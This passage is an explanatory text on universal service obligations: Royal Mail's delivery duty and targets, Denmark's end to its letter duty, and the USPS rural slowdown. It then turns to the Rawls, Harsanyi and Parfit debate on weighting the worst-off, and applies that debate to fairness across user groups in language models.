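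An independent audit found that carriers subsidized by the Connect America Fund had often certified addresses as served where they did not offer the required service. *The Efficacy of the Connect America Fund in Addressing US Internet Access Inequities* (2024), by Manda, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues, checked certified addresses in 15 states on the carriers' own websites. The carriers offered service at only 55% of the addresses, after weighting for where subsidized addresses were located, and advertised the required download speed of 10 megabits per second at only 33%. Some websites may have wrongly turned away customers whom the carrier could serve, but such errors are unlikely to explain the shortfall at two-thirds of the addresses. At the rest of these addresses, the carrier had collected monthly payments from the fund for service that the household could not order.

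## Royal Mail's duty to deliver to every address

One company, Royal Mail, has to reach every address in the United Kingdom and recover the cost from its own customers, without an equivalent of the American telephone fund. *DUSP 1*, the legal conditions that the communications regulator Ofcom places on the company, requires it to deliver letters to every home and business six days a week, at the same price nationwide. A letter from London to Shetland, an island group off the north of Scotland, costs the same as one to the next street. A First Class stamp buys next-day delivery, and a cheaper Second Class stamp buys delivery within three working days. The duty covers about 32 million addresses, though Ofcom can exempt places where geography makes delivery exceptionally difficult.

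### Why each letter costs more to deliver

Twenty years ago, Royal Mail delivered 20 billion letters a year. By 2023–24 it delivered 6.6 billion, according to Ofcom's *Protecting the postal service for the future* (2025), while the number of addresses had grown by four million since 2008. The average address used to get about 14 letters a week and now gets about four. Royal Mail's *Response to Ofcom's Call for input* (2025) forecasts 2.5 a week by 2029–30.

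The postal worker has to walk the route however few letters there are. Suppose a round of 500 addresses costs £200 a day. At 14 letters per address per week, the worker delivers about 1,170 letters a day and each costs 17p. At today's four letters a week, each costs 60p, and at 2.5 letters a week, each would cost 96p. A rural round that costs the same but has only 200 addresses costs £1.50 per letter at today's volumes, and the single price spreads that cost across everyone who buys a stamp. The example exaggerates the increase, because parcels share the cost of a real round, but Royal Mail describes its delivery network as largely fixed in scale and cost.

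Parcels now bring in more than half the revenue of the business that runs this network. Rivals can compete for parcels that are cheap to deliver and leave the rest to Royal Mail, much as a new telephone company could once serve only the city. According to nen.press' *Ofcom is failing to drive fast enough improvements to national postal service*, a committee of MPs complained in 2026 that large logistics firms were taking the profits while using Royal Mail's network for harder-to-serve places. The committee was also concerned that nobody had seriously investigated whether Royal Mail was putting profitable parcels ahead of letters.

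### What the duty costs the company

In *The future of the universal postal service* (2024), Ofcom estimated that the duty cost Royal Mail between £325 million and £675 million in 2021–22, or roughly £10 to £21 per address. It compared the company's actual profits with those it might have made if it were free to choose its own services and prices. Without the duty, Royal Mail would save money by delivering less often, but it would lose revenue because some customers would post less and it would lose a tax exemption that comes with the duty. The estimate is the saving minus the lost revenue.

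| Letter deliveries per week without the duty | Costs saved | Revenue lost | Net cost of the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £675m–£750m | £250m–£525m | £150m–£500m |
| 2.5 | £750m–£850m | £275m–£525m | £225m–£575m |
| 2 | £875m–£975m | £300m–£550m | £325m–£675m |
| 1 | £1,125m–£1,250m | £400m–£650m | £475m–£850m |

A company seeking the highest profit would choose one delivery a week. Ofcom trusted the estimate for one delivery less than the others because customers' reaction to such a large change is hard to predict. Its final range is therefore the same as the range for two deliveries.

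Ofcom assumed that, without the duty, Royal Mail would still deliver to every address at one price. Delivering less often would make even remote addresses worth serving, and surcharges for them would apply to too little post to change the result much. So almost all of the estimated cost comes from visiting everybody six days a week, rather than from including the places that are hardest to reach. Nobody has tested Ofcom's assumption. If it is right, the cost depends much more on the level of the guaranteed minimum than on whether it extends to the last few addresses.

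The result also depends on how an accountant divides shared costs, as it did for telephone lines. The duty covers only some of Royal Mail's post. Suppose a delivery round costs £10 and the bag holds one stamped letter that the duty covers and nine items that it doesn't. An accountant can charge the letter £1, its share of the work, or the full £10, since someone would have to make the round even if the letter were the only item. Ofcom's *A7 Our approach to the net cost calculation* tries both methods. The first turns the cost into a benefit of £457 million a year, and the second raises the cost to £1.9 billion. Ofcom rejected the first because it ignores how the duty helped shape the network. It rejected the second because a company with such a network would use it to carry other things too.

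The law allows Ofcom to assess formally whether this burden is unfair. Ofcom could then recommend that other postal companies or customers contribute, which would bring Britain closer to the American system. In 2024, Ofcom looked for ways to make the duty cheaper instead of starting that process.

### Fewer second-class deliveries

Since 28 July 2025, Royal Mail has been free to deliver Second Class letters on alternate weekdays, as Ofcom's *Reforming the postal service so it delivers what people need* (2025) explains. An address can now get five Second Class deliveries in two weeks instead of twelve. The letters still have to arrive within three working days. First Class stays at six days a week. People told Ofcom they valued it for the occasional urgent letter, and Ofcom can't change the six-day minimum alone because Parliament set it.

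Ofcom expected the change to save between £250 million and £425 million a year, while Royal Mail expects up to £300 million. Much of the saving depends on bulk mail from banks, hospitals and other large organizations, which makes up 63% of letters. The duty does not cover bulk mail, but Ofcom also changed the bulk mail rules so that most of it could follow the new timetable. On these figures, the reform could recover a large part of the duty's cost without dropping any address or raising the price for remote ones.

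Ofcom also changed the delivery targets in its *Review of the universal postal service and other postal regulation* (2025). The new targets took effect in April 2026, according to Print Monthly's *Ofcom confirms major changes to UK postal system* (2025).

| What Royal Mail must achieve | Old target | New target |
|---|---|---|
| First Class letters delivered the next working day | 93% | 90% |
| Second Class letters delivered within three working days | 98.5% | 95% |
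| First Class letters delivered the next working day, in each postcode area | 91.5% | 87% |
| First Class letters delivered within three working days | none | 99% |
| Second Class letters delivered within five working days | none | 99% |

Ofcom argued for lower targets on the grounds that higher ones cost more to meet, which would push up prices, and that people would rather accept slightly slower post than pay more. In its 2020 survey, a 90% target for First Class met 97% of people's needs, compared with 98% for the existing one. Germany's three-day target is 95%, and Poland's and Norway's are 85%. In a later survey of 3,145 adults, only 4% expected the proposed changes to affect them very significantly. The average result is good, but it can't show whether the 4% had another way to get urgent post.

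The Communication Workers Union (CWU), which represents postal workers, accepted the reforms as necessary for a sustainable business, according to CWU Eastern No5 Branch's *OFCOM ANNOUNCEMENT* (2025). Citizens Advice (2025), a charity that speaks for consumers, warned that the reforms didn't guarantee better reliability or lower prices and might make things worse.

### Average, area and backstop targets

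The 90% target is an average over the whole country and the whole year, excluding the Christmas period. If the country consisted of 100 equally busy towns, Royal Mail could deliver every First Class letter on time in 90 of them, deliver all the post in the other ten three weeks late, and still meet the target.

An average target also gives the company no reason to hurry once a letter is late. A late letter counts as one failure whether it arrives a day late or a month late, so a manager who is short of staff can improve the figures by sending out today's letters and leaving yesterday's undelivered. Many people had complained to Ofcom about letters that took weeks to arrive.

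The 99% backstop deals with both problems. In the example, nine of the ten neglected towns would have to get their post within three working days, and only one could wait weeks. The company also has a reason to deliver late letters within that limit. Ofcom doesn't need to identify the worst-served people in advance, because the rule applies to any very late letter. Hashimoto and colleagues' method similarly gives extra weight to high losses without requiring data on which group they come from.

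But the 99% backstop is also a national figure. The United Kingdom has 124 postcode areas, so if post were spread evenly, each would have about 0.8% of it. Royal Mail could then deliver every First Class letter in one area weeks late and still meet the target. Ofcom first proposed 99.5%, a target Royal Mail would have missed if this happened in an area of average size, but could still have met if the area were small.

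The area target closes this gap for most of the country. Royal Mail has to deliver at least 87% of stamped and metered First Class post the next day in every postcode area except HS (the Outer Hebrides), KW (Orkney and the far north of the Scottish mainland) and ZE (Shetland). It must publish its results for these three areas, but it has no target to meet there. People in Shetland pay the same for a stamp as everyone else and have the same right to six deliveries a week, yet next-day delivery could fail there most of the time without breaching any area target. The three areas are probably exempt because post to the islands depends on ferries and flights. Exempting them lowers the cost of the guarantee by leaving out the places where it would be most expensive to meet.

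A postcode area can also do well overall while part of it does badly. Royal Mail therefore has to follow a code of practice for finding and fixing serious failures in smaller districts, but the rules set no minimum percentage for a district. Second Class post has no area target.

A developer could combine the same three kinds of target for a language model: an average for all users, a minimum for each known group, and a limit on the share of all answers that are very bad. The limit would partly protect groups that the developer hadn't identified, but a small group could still receive nearly all the very bad answers it allows.

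### Missed targets and a late rollout

Royal Mail has not met even the reduced targets. EconoTimes' *Royal Mail's Second-Quarter Delivery Rates Fall Below Targets* (2026) gives its results for the first half of the 2026–27 financial year.

| | First Class, next working day | Second Class, within three working days |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 90% | 95% |
| April to June 2026 | 85% | 91.4% |
| July to September 2026 | 82.5% | 87.2% |

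These are still better than the result for the year to March 2026, when only 75.7% of First Class letters arrived on time, according to Sledge (2026) in *'Unacceptable performance': Ofcom launches investigation into Royal Mail over missed delivery targets*. No postcode area reached 90% that year. The Paisley area, in the west of Scotland, had the lowest rate, 62.7%, as Sledge (2026) reported in *Royal Mail failing delivery targets in every UK postcode area*. That area includes a large town near Glasgow and remote islands such as Islay and Tiree, so its average doesn't show which of them Royal Mail served badly.

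Ofcom fined Royal Mail more than £16 million in the 18 months to January 2025. It then imposed a £21 million fine for 2024–25, reduced from £30 million because Royal Mail admitted liability, The Independent reported. In June 2026, Ofcom opened an investigation into 2025–26.

These fines are small compared with the cost of better service. Royal Mail plans to invest £500 million over five years to meet the targets by April 2027, according to its *OVERVIEW OF QUALITY OF SERVICE PERFORMANCE QUARTER 1 2026/27* (2026). That is £100 million a year, nearly five times the £21 million fine. If missing a target costs less than meeting it, the target is a weak guarantee. But a much larger fine would take money from the only company that delivers letters to the whole country. Royal Mail lost £419 million in 2022–23 and £348 million in 2023–24 before returning to profit. In a July 2026 letter, reproduced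 in Beyond The Vote's *Letter from Ofcom relating to the Committee's Report* (2026), Ofcom warned that persistent failure might raise "more fundamental questions about the long-term provision" of the service.

The savings have also been slow to arrive. When Ofcom announced the reform in July 2025, Royal Mail expected to need 12 to 18 months to implement it, as Black (2025) told a parliamentary committee in *Reform to the universal postal service*. It began the national rollout only in June 2026, after reaching a deal with the CWU. Williams (2026) reports in *Royal Mail delays full rollout of postal overhaul until after Christmas* that in October the company and the union agreed to postpone the change at the last 107 delivery offices until after Christmas. Nearly 1,100 had already switched, according to BriefTea's *Royal Mail Delays Second-Class Post Shake-Up Until After Christmas*.

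Delivery got worse as the new system spread. Royal Mail says offices need time to adjust, which is plausible, but two quarters of results can't show whether the problem is temporary. The union blames a shortage of staff and says almost 400 postal workers resign every week (Ingham, 2026, *Royal Mail losing almost 400 postmen a week, CWU claims*). In *THE FUTURE OF ROYAL MAIL* (2026), CWU Eastern No5 Branch sets out the union's argument that worse terms for newer employees make it hard to recruit and keep workers, and that rivals undercut the company through bogus self-employment. It also accuses Ofcom of acting against the interests of the universal service.

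In a statement on October 16, 2026, Ofcom said that the cost of delivering each letter had risen as volumes fell, and that the universal service had needed urgent reform to survive. It also called Royal Mail's recent delivery performance unacceptable. The statement, which the trade site Post & Parcel published as *Ofcom: Royal Mail's financial position is stark* (2026), was mainly a proposal about stamp prices.

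### A price cap for everyone or discounts for some

Ofcom has capped the price of a Second Class stamp since 2012, and the present cap lets it rise only with inflation. Royal Mail can set its own First Class price. The cap exists because Royal Mail has no national competitor for delivering letters to the door, so Ofcom can't rely on competition to keep the price down. The cap protects people who can't afford to post letters, while the single national price protects people who live in places that are expensive to deliver to. American telephone policy makes a similar division between Lifeline and the High Cost program.

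Royal Mail wants to replace the cap with a discount for people on low incomes. It estimates that the average household spends about 24p a week on stamps for letters and the poorest tenth about 12p. If prices rose by half and people posted as much as before, the average household would pay about £6.20 more a year and the poorest tenth about £3.10 more. By that measure, a cap saves the average household twice as much as the poorest tenth, and most of the benefit goes to people who could manage without it. Royal Mail also points out that a heavier Second Class letter costs 87p, while the equivalent costs £2.42 in France and £3.39 in Denmark, which has ended its universal letter duty.

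This is a good argument against relying on a cap alone, but it has weaknesses. Poor households may spend little on stamps because they already go without. A discount reaches only those who know about it and can prove they qualify, while a cap reaches everyone who buys a stamp. Group DRO has the same limitation as the discount, since it can protect only groups that someone has labelled. Royal Mail also has an interest in the outcome. It wants to fund the scheme without taxpayers' money, so other customers would have to cover the discounts. Without a cap, the company could raise their prices by more than the discounts cost.

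Consumer Scotland, a public body that represents consumers, supports discounts on stamps for people on low incomes in addition to the price cap on Second Class stamps. In *Ofcom urged to keep price cap for Second-Class stamps*, it warns that removing the cap would raise costs for many other consumers and for small businesses. Citizens Advice wants Ofcom to block any increase in stamp prices for as long as Royal Mail misses its annual targets, and says the company is on course to miss the First Class target for a tenth year in a row. A freeze would give Royal Mail a stronger reason to improve than a £21 million fine does, but it would also reduce the revenue available for improvements.

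In October, Ofcom proposed keeping the cap for everyone until March 2028, a year longer than planned. It intends to consult on a long-term approach in 2027, when it expects to have better evidence of what the new delivery system has achieved.

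## Denmark's end to its letter duty, and the American duty that remains

Ofcom let Royal Mail deliver some letters less often but still required it to reach every address. Denmark went further and, on January 1, 2024, stopped requiring a designated company to carry letters nationwide. PostNord, the national postal operator, delivered its last letter on December 30, 2025. The United States still has a broad duty to deliver mail, but the duty has few fixed standards. Letters from much of rural America now take longer to arrive, although Congress didn't change the law.

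### Why Denmark ended the duty

The Danish post carried nearly 1.5 billion letters at its peak, according to Semafor's *Danish postal service stops delivering letters after 400 years* (2025). The Universal Postal Union's *Denmark's postal reform* puts the number at 196 million in 2020, 147 million in 2023 and about 90 million in 2025. Much of the fall happened because the government made a digital mailbox mandatory for official post. About 95% of residents over 15 now have one, and about 5% are formally exempt.

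Peter Hilmer Fuglsang-Damgaard, an official at the Danish transport ministry, told the Universal Postal Union why the government changed the law. PostNord had said letters were no longer economically sustainable, and the state paid it an estimated 150 million kroner (about $23 million) in 2023 to cover the duty's cost. A 2022 study had also found that postal companies delivered nationwide at a single price because it made commercial sense, not because the law required it. Ofcom assumed much the same about Royal Mail, so Denmark's change is a partial test of that assumption.

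Fuglsang-Damgaard argues that Denmark did not abolish universal service, because the state is still responsible for it under international rules and now relies on the market to provide it. A licensed nationwide provider must offer at least one letter or parcel service at the same price across the country, but it can set that price as high as it likes. Because a parcel service is enough, the license doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry letters. If nobody does, the transport minister can appoint a company and pay it, or invite bids for a contract.

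### Faster letters at more than twice the price

DAO, now the only nationwide letter carrier, also delivers newspapers, magazines and parcels, and spreads the cost of its rounds across all of them. *Two years without the postal USO in Denmark* (2026), by Copenhagen Economics, a consultancy that advises postal operators, reports that DAO delivered 99% of letters within five days and 88% within two. PostNord's figures for letters handed in at shops were 90% and 24%. The old duty required 93% within five days.

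The price of PostNord's cheapest letter rose from 12 kroner (€1.60) in 2023 to 25 kroner in 2024, though the new price covered letters of up to 100 grams instead of 50. In 2025, the two companies' cheapest letters cost 33 and 39 kroner. The Local reported that when the parties agreed on the reform, a spokesperson for the libertarian Liberal Alliance predicted better service "for the right prices". Delivery did become faster, but people who rarely sent anything urgent may have preferred the old price.

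Posting a letter also became less convenient. PostNord removed about 2,500 street mailboxes after the reform, and DAO installed about 1,500 inside shops. Copenhagen Economics calls access broadly comparable, which is a generous assessment. Elikofer (2024) notes that the new law sets no minimum number of mailboxes.

### The groups Denmark still protects

The government identified three services that the market might not provide, and paid for each separately.

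| Service | Arrangement | Public money |
|---|---|---|
| Free post for blind and visually impaired people | DAO carries it under a contract | 13.7 million kroner a year |
| Post to 14 small islands | Island communities can apply for money from a fund | About 11 million kroner |
| International mail | DAO and PostNord share the work | About 110 million kroner |

The first two protections are cheap, together costing about 25 million kroner, a sixth of what the state had been paying PostNord. The cost per person can still be high. Each island has fewer than 1,000 inhabitants, so the fund comes to at least 785 kroner per resident. The fund pays communities instead of postal companies, and the communities can spend the money on a local deliverer's wages, a cargo bike or a collection point at the harbor. Most of the public money goes to international mail. If all three figures are annual, total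 public spending is about 135 million kroner, only a tenth less than before the reform.

The government had planned to award all three services by competitive bidding, but it did so only for blind people's post. DAO won that contract with a bid reportedly about a third of PostNord's. PostNord then announced that it would stop carrying letters, which left DAO as the only likely bidder for the islands, so the government abandoned that tender. It also abandoned the tender for international mail, because only PostNord had the necessary airport facilities and expertise. A government that plans to protect a few groups through competitive bidding therefore needs more than one company able to provide the service.

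### People who still get their post on paper

Most Danish letters now go to the 5% of residents who are exempt from digital mail, but none of the three measures is specifically for them. They can still receive official letters on paper, but delivery depends on DAO continuing to find the business worthwhile, though the minister can intervene if it doesn't. Copenhagen Economics doubts that these residents' mail alone would support a network reaching every household on commercial terms.

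There is little evidence about how these people have fared. Fuglsang-Damgaard says complaints have remained stable and mostly concern the quality of service, and the minister has not needed to intervene. But the ministry designed the reform, and a stable number of complaints could also mean that people who avoid digital services don't know how to complain.

The delivery figures are more reliable but still inconclusive. They date from May 2025, before DAO took over PostNord's remaining letters. DAO delivered at least 99% of letters within five days in all five Danish regions, but Copenhagen Economics gives no separate results for the islands or for people exempt from digital mail.

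### What the American duty requires and costs

The United States Postal Service (USPS) must provide "prompt, reliable, and efficient services to patrons in all areas". It has to deliver six days a week, which Congress made a permanent requirement in 2022, and a First-Class letter must cost the same to send anywhere in the country. But USPS itself decides how many days a letter may take. Before a nationwide change, it must ask its regulator, the Postal Regulatory Commission, for an opinion, which it doesn't have to follow.

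The Postal Regulatory Commission estimates the duty's cost each year by adding up what USPS would save or earn if it could drop particular services. The latest estimate, in the Commission's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), is $6.59 billion for fiscal year 2024, or about $39 per address.

| What the law requires | Estimated cost, fiscal year 2024 |
|---|---|
| Delivering on six days a week instead of five | $3,351 million |
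| Discounts for nonprofits and other favored senders | $1,217 million |
| Keeping small post offices open | $840 million |
| Running the Postal Inspection Service, which investigates postal crime | $593 million |
| Carrying newspapers and magazines at a loss | $338 million |
| Flying goods to remote parts of Alaska | $134 million |
| Charging one price for First-Class letters | $73 million |
| Free post office boxes where there is no home delivery | $39 million |

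For small post offices, the Commission starts with the $1,031 million that USPS would save on staff by closing them. It then subtracts $191 million for the income lost from rented boxes and the cost of having rural mail carriers take over the work.

Half of the total comes from the sixth delivery day, which everybody gets. Small post offices, Alaskan flights and free boxes together make up only 15%. In Ofcom's estimate for Royal Mail, most of the cost also came from frequent delivery, not from remote addresses. But the American calculation includes no saving from ending delivery on remote routes, so it understates the cost of reaching them.

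USPS has a monopoly on carrying most letters and on putting mail in mailboxes, rather than an equivalent of the telephone fund. The Commission values the monopoly at $5.92 billion, the profit that USPS might lose to a rival that was 10% more efficient and charged 10% less. Other assumptions give values from $0.13 billion to $11.61 billion. Brookings points out that, by the Commission's main estimates, the monopoly has been worth less than the duty costs every year since at least 2019.

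### How an average hid the rural slowdown

Trucks used to bring mail to a typical post office in the morning and collect outgoing mail in the afternoon. To save money, USPS decided to end the afternoon collection at post offices more than 50 miles from a regional processing center. Letters posted there now wait until the next day.

USPS defended the plan using the total volume of mail. In the classes where it has little competition, it expected 6% of mail to get a slower delivery standard and 11% a faster one. It also concluded that the plan would mostly affect urban communities, since only 20% of the slowed mail came from rural areas. But rural areas sent only 5% of the mail, so their share of the slowed mail was four times their share of the total.

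The Postal Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Opinion on the Operational and Service Standard Changes* (2025) called this approach misleading, because busy areas can hide what happens in quiet ones. The Commission instead counted routes between pairs of areas, giving each route equal weight. For First-Class letters mailed individually, 64.0% of routes from rural areas would become slower, compared with 38.3% of other routes.

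Counting routes gives a route that hardly anyone uses as much weight as a busy one. The Commission also criticized the volume data, which relied on a two-week count in which mail carriers converted feet of mail into numbers of letters. But the USPS figures lead to nearly the same conclusion. USPS expected 39.3% of individually posted letters to get a slower standard. Rural areas sent 15% of all such letters and 25% of the slowed ones, so about 66% of rural letters would be slower ($0.25 \times 39.3\% / 0.15$), compared with 35% of the rest. USPS reported its figures in a way that made this gap hard to see.

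The Commission advised USPS to reconsider. It said that the plan appeared inconsistent with the duty to provide prompt service in all areas, but that it had too little information to decide whether the plan broke the ban on "undue or unreasonable" discrimination between users. USPS (2025) replied that the slower standard would affect a minority of its volume and that delivery would stay within the existing range of two to five days. USPS introduced the change in April 2025. It also stopped counting Sundays and holidays as days in transit, so some letters can take six days or more and still count as on time.

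### What auditors found in 2026

By May 2026, the change was in effect in about 17,600 ZIP codes, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Assessment of Postal Service's Network Changes* (2026). When complete, it will affect 86% of the rural population and 45% of the urban population, including every ZIP code in Louisiana, South Dakota, Vermont, West Virginia and Wyoming. The delivery standard has gone from two days to four for a letter from one corner of Vermont to another, and from three days to five between Pierre and Rapid City, South Dakota, which are about 172 miles apart.

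Mail from the affected areas is also late more often, even by the slower standard. At first, on-time delivery of First-Class Mail was nearly eight percentage points lower there than elsewhere, and the gap widened after USPS relaxed the standards. The kind of mail may explain part of the gap. USPS managers pointed out that the affected areas mostly send individual letters, which pass through the whole network, while the figures for other areas include mainly commercial mail.

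The reorganization also hurt customers in Atlanta, whom a rule protecting only rural areas would not have covered. In the 12 weeks after USPS opened a new regional center there in 2024, on-time delivery of letters with a three-day standard from the Georgia district fell to 48.9%, from 76.4% in the 12 weeks before. The national figure fell from 83.5% to 74.8%.

The savings have not restored USPS's finances. Annual transport spending fell by about $755 million between 2021 and 2025, and labor costs for processing and delivery fell by about $2 billion, partly because there was less mail. But USPS lost $8.98 billion in 2025, almost as much as the $9.18 billion it lost in 2020. Managers say the losses would have been worse without the savings. The loss fell to $6.5 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to *USPS warns of major changes to post offices and mail delivery* (Sanders, 2026), but Postmaster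 General David Steiner warned of drastic changes in the number of post offices unless Congress helps. Small post offices are mostly in rural or remote places, so rural customers could lose out again.

The inspector general recommended that USPS find ways to speed up mail in the worst-affected places. USPS agreed and set a deadline of November 30, 2026. GAO's *U.S. Postal Service*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, found that USPS had lowered its delivery targets in fiscal year 2021 and had missed most of them since. The report recommended that USPS explain publicly how it will improve. Neither recommendation requires USPS to restore the afternoon collections.

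### Exact promises and vague ones

Through years of losses, USPS has kept the parts of its duty that are defined exactly. It still delivers six days a week and charges one price for a First-Class letter. Speed was not defined exactly, so USPS could save money by making letters slower. The Washington Examiner's *Postal regulator asks Congress to clarify USPS's responsibilities* (2026) reports that the Commission's acting chairman, Robert Taub, asked Congress in June 2026 to define the duty clearly. A clearer definition would help rural customers only if it included a minimum speed. It could also lower costs by requiring less service.

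Denmark's protections are easier to enforce because each has a budget and covers a defined set of people or services. But they leave out other people who may need help. For example, an elderly Dane who can't use a digital mailbox and wants to write to a friend has no protection against a price that has more than doubled.

An AI developer that promises to serve every language well, but sets no minimum score, is making the American kind of promise. It can let quality in Yoruba fall without breaking any of its own rules. If it instead guarantees a score in ten named languages, users can check whether it has kept its promise, but speakers of an eleventh are in much the same position as that elderly Dane.

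## The arguments for each rule, and what people choose

American and British service duties aim to guarantee a minimum, but neither Rawls nor Harsanyi thought this was the right goal for a society. Rawls wanted to give priority to the worst-off, and Harsanyi wanted to maximize the average. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a view between the two, and experimenters have since asked thousands of people to choose for themselves.

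### Choosing rules without knowing your place

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagines people agreeing on principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They don't know their own class, talents or interests, so nobody can choose rules to favor themselves, and Rawls counts whatever they agree on as fair. He argues that they would first guarantee everyone the same basic liberties and fair opportunities. They would then accept inequalities of income and power only where these bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last requirement the difference principle, and it amounts to the worst-off rule applied to a whole society.

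Rawls thought it was sometimes reasonable to plan for the worst, and he named three conditions that make it so: people cannot estimate how likely each outcome is, they care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and the alternatives include outcomes that nobody could accept, such as slavery. The choice among models P, Q and R hardly meets these conditions. A developer can often estimate how many users belong to each group, users with adequate answers still gain from better ones, and a mediocre answer rarely ruins a life. But wrong advice about a drug dose could ruin one, so the third condition may hold for some uses.

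Rawls also limited what the principle covers. In a passage that *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes, he applies it to income and wealth and to organizations that "make use of differences in authority and responsibility". He added in 1974 that he did not mean it for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* goes further and recommends that any inequality affected by AI systems should benefit the least advantaged most. That recommendation is easier to defend for a model that advises courts on bail than for one that rewrites emails.

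Rawls's "least advantaged" are the people with the worst prospects in life, who may not be the people a product serves worst. A wealthy user whose language a model handles badly is in the worst-served group, just as wealthy ranch owners were among the subsidized telephone customers. So someone can accept everything Rawls says about society and still reject the worst-off rule for training a language model.

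### Harsanyi's case for the average

Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in 1953, before Rawls did, and drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in the society would maximize the expected result, which is the average across everybody. In the example of the three models, that person has a 90% chance of being a majority user and a 10% chance of being a minority user. Choosing R over P then means giving up a 90% chance of an extra 0.28 to avoid a 10% chance of getting 0.32 less.

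Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, uses a choice of jobs to illustrate what he sees as Rawls's mistake. You live in New York and can have a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly there to take it. If you judge each option by its worst outcome, you must take the New York job because the plane could crash, however unlikely that is. By the same reasoning, you could never cross a street. Harsanyi grants that planning for the worst is sometimes sensible, but only where maximizing the expected result would lead to much the same choice.

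Harsanyi's moral counterexamples vary more in quality. In one, a doctor has enough antibiotic for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few more months even with treatment. Harsanyi says the difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is less fortunate. But whoever goes untreated dies now, so if the patients' lives have been equally good so far, the worst outcome is the same either way. Rawls's more detailed version of the principle breaks such ties by comparing how the next-worst-off person fares, so the healthy patient would get the drug.

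Harsanyi's objection to absolute priority is harder to answer. Under the difference principle, the smallest gain to the worst-off person outweighs any loss to any number of others, as long as they remain better off. Harsanyi imagines a treatment that slightly improves one severely disabled person's condition but costs so much that other people have to go without higher education. Rawls accepted such implications because he thought sacrificing the worst-off for a larger total would treat them merely as means to other people's ends. Harsanyi replied that denying people a resource they never owned does not treat them merely as means. If it did, denying someone a large benefit to give another person a trivial one would be a worse case of the same wrong.

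In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that neither Rawls nor Harsanyi made a technical mistake about rational choice. Rawls left probabilities out because he wanted principles that free people could justify to one another, while Harsanyi included them because he wanted a judgment that counts everyone's good impersonally. On this reading, decision theory cannot settle which rule is right, because each man built his moral ideal into the thought experiment.

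### A theorem that needs no veil

Harsanyi's 1955 theorem rests on three assumptions. Each person's preferences among gambles follow the standard theory of rational choice, in which a gamble's value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The moral ranking of options follows the same theory. And if everyone is indifferent between two options, the moral ranking places them equally. Under these assumptions, the moral ranking must order options by a weighted sum of individuals' utilities.

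The theorem alone does not make the weights equal. One can assume equal weights, but *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that Harsanyi didn't think this necessary, because an equal chance of being anyone already implies them.

An example with two people and three outcomes shows how the worst-off rule conflicts with these assumptions. X gives them 1 and 0, Y gives them 0 and 1, and Z gives them 0.4 each. A coin toss between X and Y has an expected value of 0.5 for each person, so both prefer it to Z. The worst-off rule picks Z instead, because it scores X and Y at 0 and so scores a toss between them at 0, below Z's 0.4.

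A defender of the rule can reply that what matters is how people end up, and one person still ends up with nothing after the toss. The rule could instead compare each person's expected result. It would then pick the toss, but it would violate the standard theory by rating a toss between two outcomes above either outcome. The method that chose system prompts at random compared expected results.

Aouad and colleagues cite the theorem to justify average satisfaction as the goal of training, but the theorem is about utilities measured by people's choices among gambles, while a reward model measures how consistently people choose one answer over another. The theorem also doesn't establish that one person's unit of utility is worth as much as another's, which averaging across people assumes.

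### Extra weight without absolute priority

Parfit stated his alternative in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." The extra weight is limited, so a large enough gain to better-off people can outweigh a small gain to worse-off ones. Someone who holds this view can prefer Q to P because the minority gains 0.30 from a low level, but reject R because each majority user loses 0.18 while each minority user gains only 0.02.

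Parfit distinguished this view from a belief in equality. He compared being badly off to living at a high altitude, where people find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. On this view, a benefit to someone badly off matters more because of how badly off that person is, regardless of how anyone else is doing.

This distinction matters because of the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody. Parfit's example was blinding the sighted so that they are no better off than the blind. Similarly, a developer could close GPT-5's gap between English and Twi in mathematics by lowering its English accuracy from 97% to 47%. Some believers in equality, such as the philosopher Larry Temkin, accept that such changes would be better in one respect but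 say they would be much worse overall.

The objection therefore applies to developers who try to narrow the gap between groups, as some fairness methods for classifiers did. It doesn't apply to Parfit's view or the average rule, since both count a loss that helps nobody as a change for the worse. It doesn't apply to the floor rule either, because such a loss lowers the average that the rule maximizes. The worst-off rule never ranks levelling down as an improvement, but it can rank it as no worse. For example, a model that gave the majority 0.95 and the minority 0.62 would tie with R, although it is better for the majority and no worse for the minority. Rawls's tie-breaking version of the rule would choose that model over R.

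Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) offers a philosophical defense of the floor rule, arguing that what matters morally is that everyone has enough. But a floor brings back absolute priority for groups below it. With a minimum of 0.5, lifting one group from 0.49 to 0.50 justifies any loss to groups that stay above 0.5, while lifting it from 0.50 to 0.60 gets no special weight. Harsanyi's objection applies to a floor whenever raising the last few people to it requires very large losses for others.

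### One formula from the average to the minimum

Economists have a standard formula for choosing how much extra weight the worse-off get. With $w_g$ as group $g$'s share of users and $u_g$ as its satisfaction, a policy's score is

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\sum_g w_g\, u_g^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}, \qquad W_1 = \prod_g u_g^{\,w_g}$$

At $\alpha = 0$, the score is the average satisfaction. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the satisfaction of the worst-served group. In between, it is the satisfaction level that, if everybody had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. Any positive, finite $\alpha$ gives a version of Parfit's view. A small gain to someone with satisfaction $u$ counts in proportion to $1/u^\alpha$, so it counts twice as much for someone who is half as satisfied at $\alpha = 1$, and four times as much at $\alpha = 2$.

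| $\alpha$ | P (0.90 / 0.30) | Q (0.80 / 0.60) | R (0.62 / 0.62) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.840 | 0.780 | 0.620 | P |
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.777 | 0.620 | P |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.620 | Q |
| 10 | 0.387 | 0.732 | 0.620 | Q |
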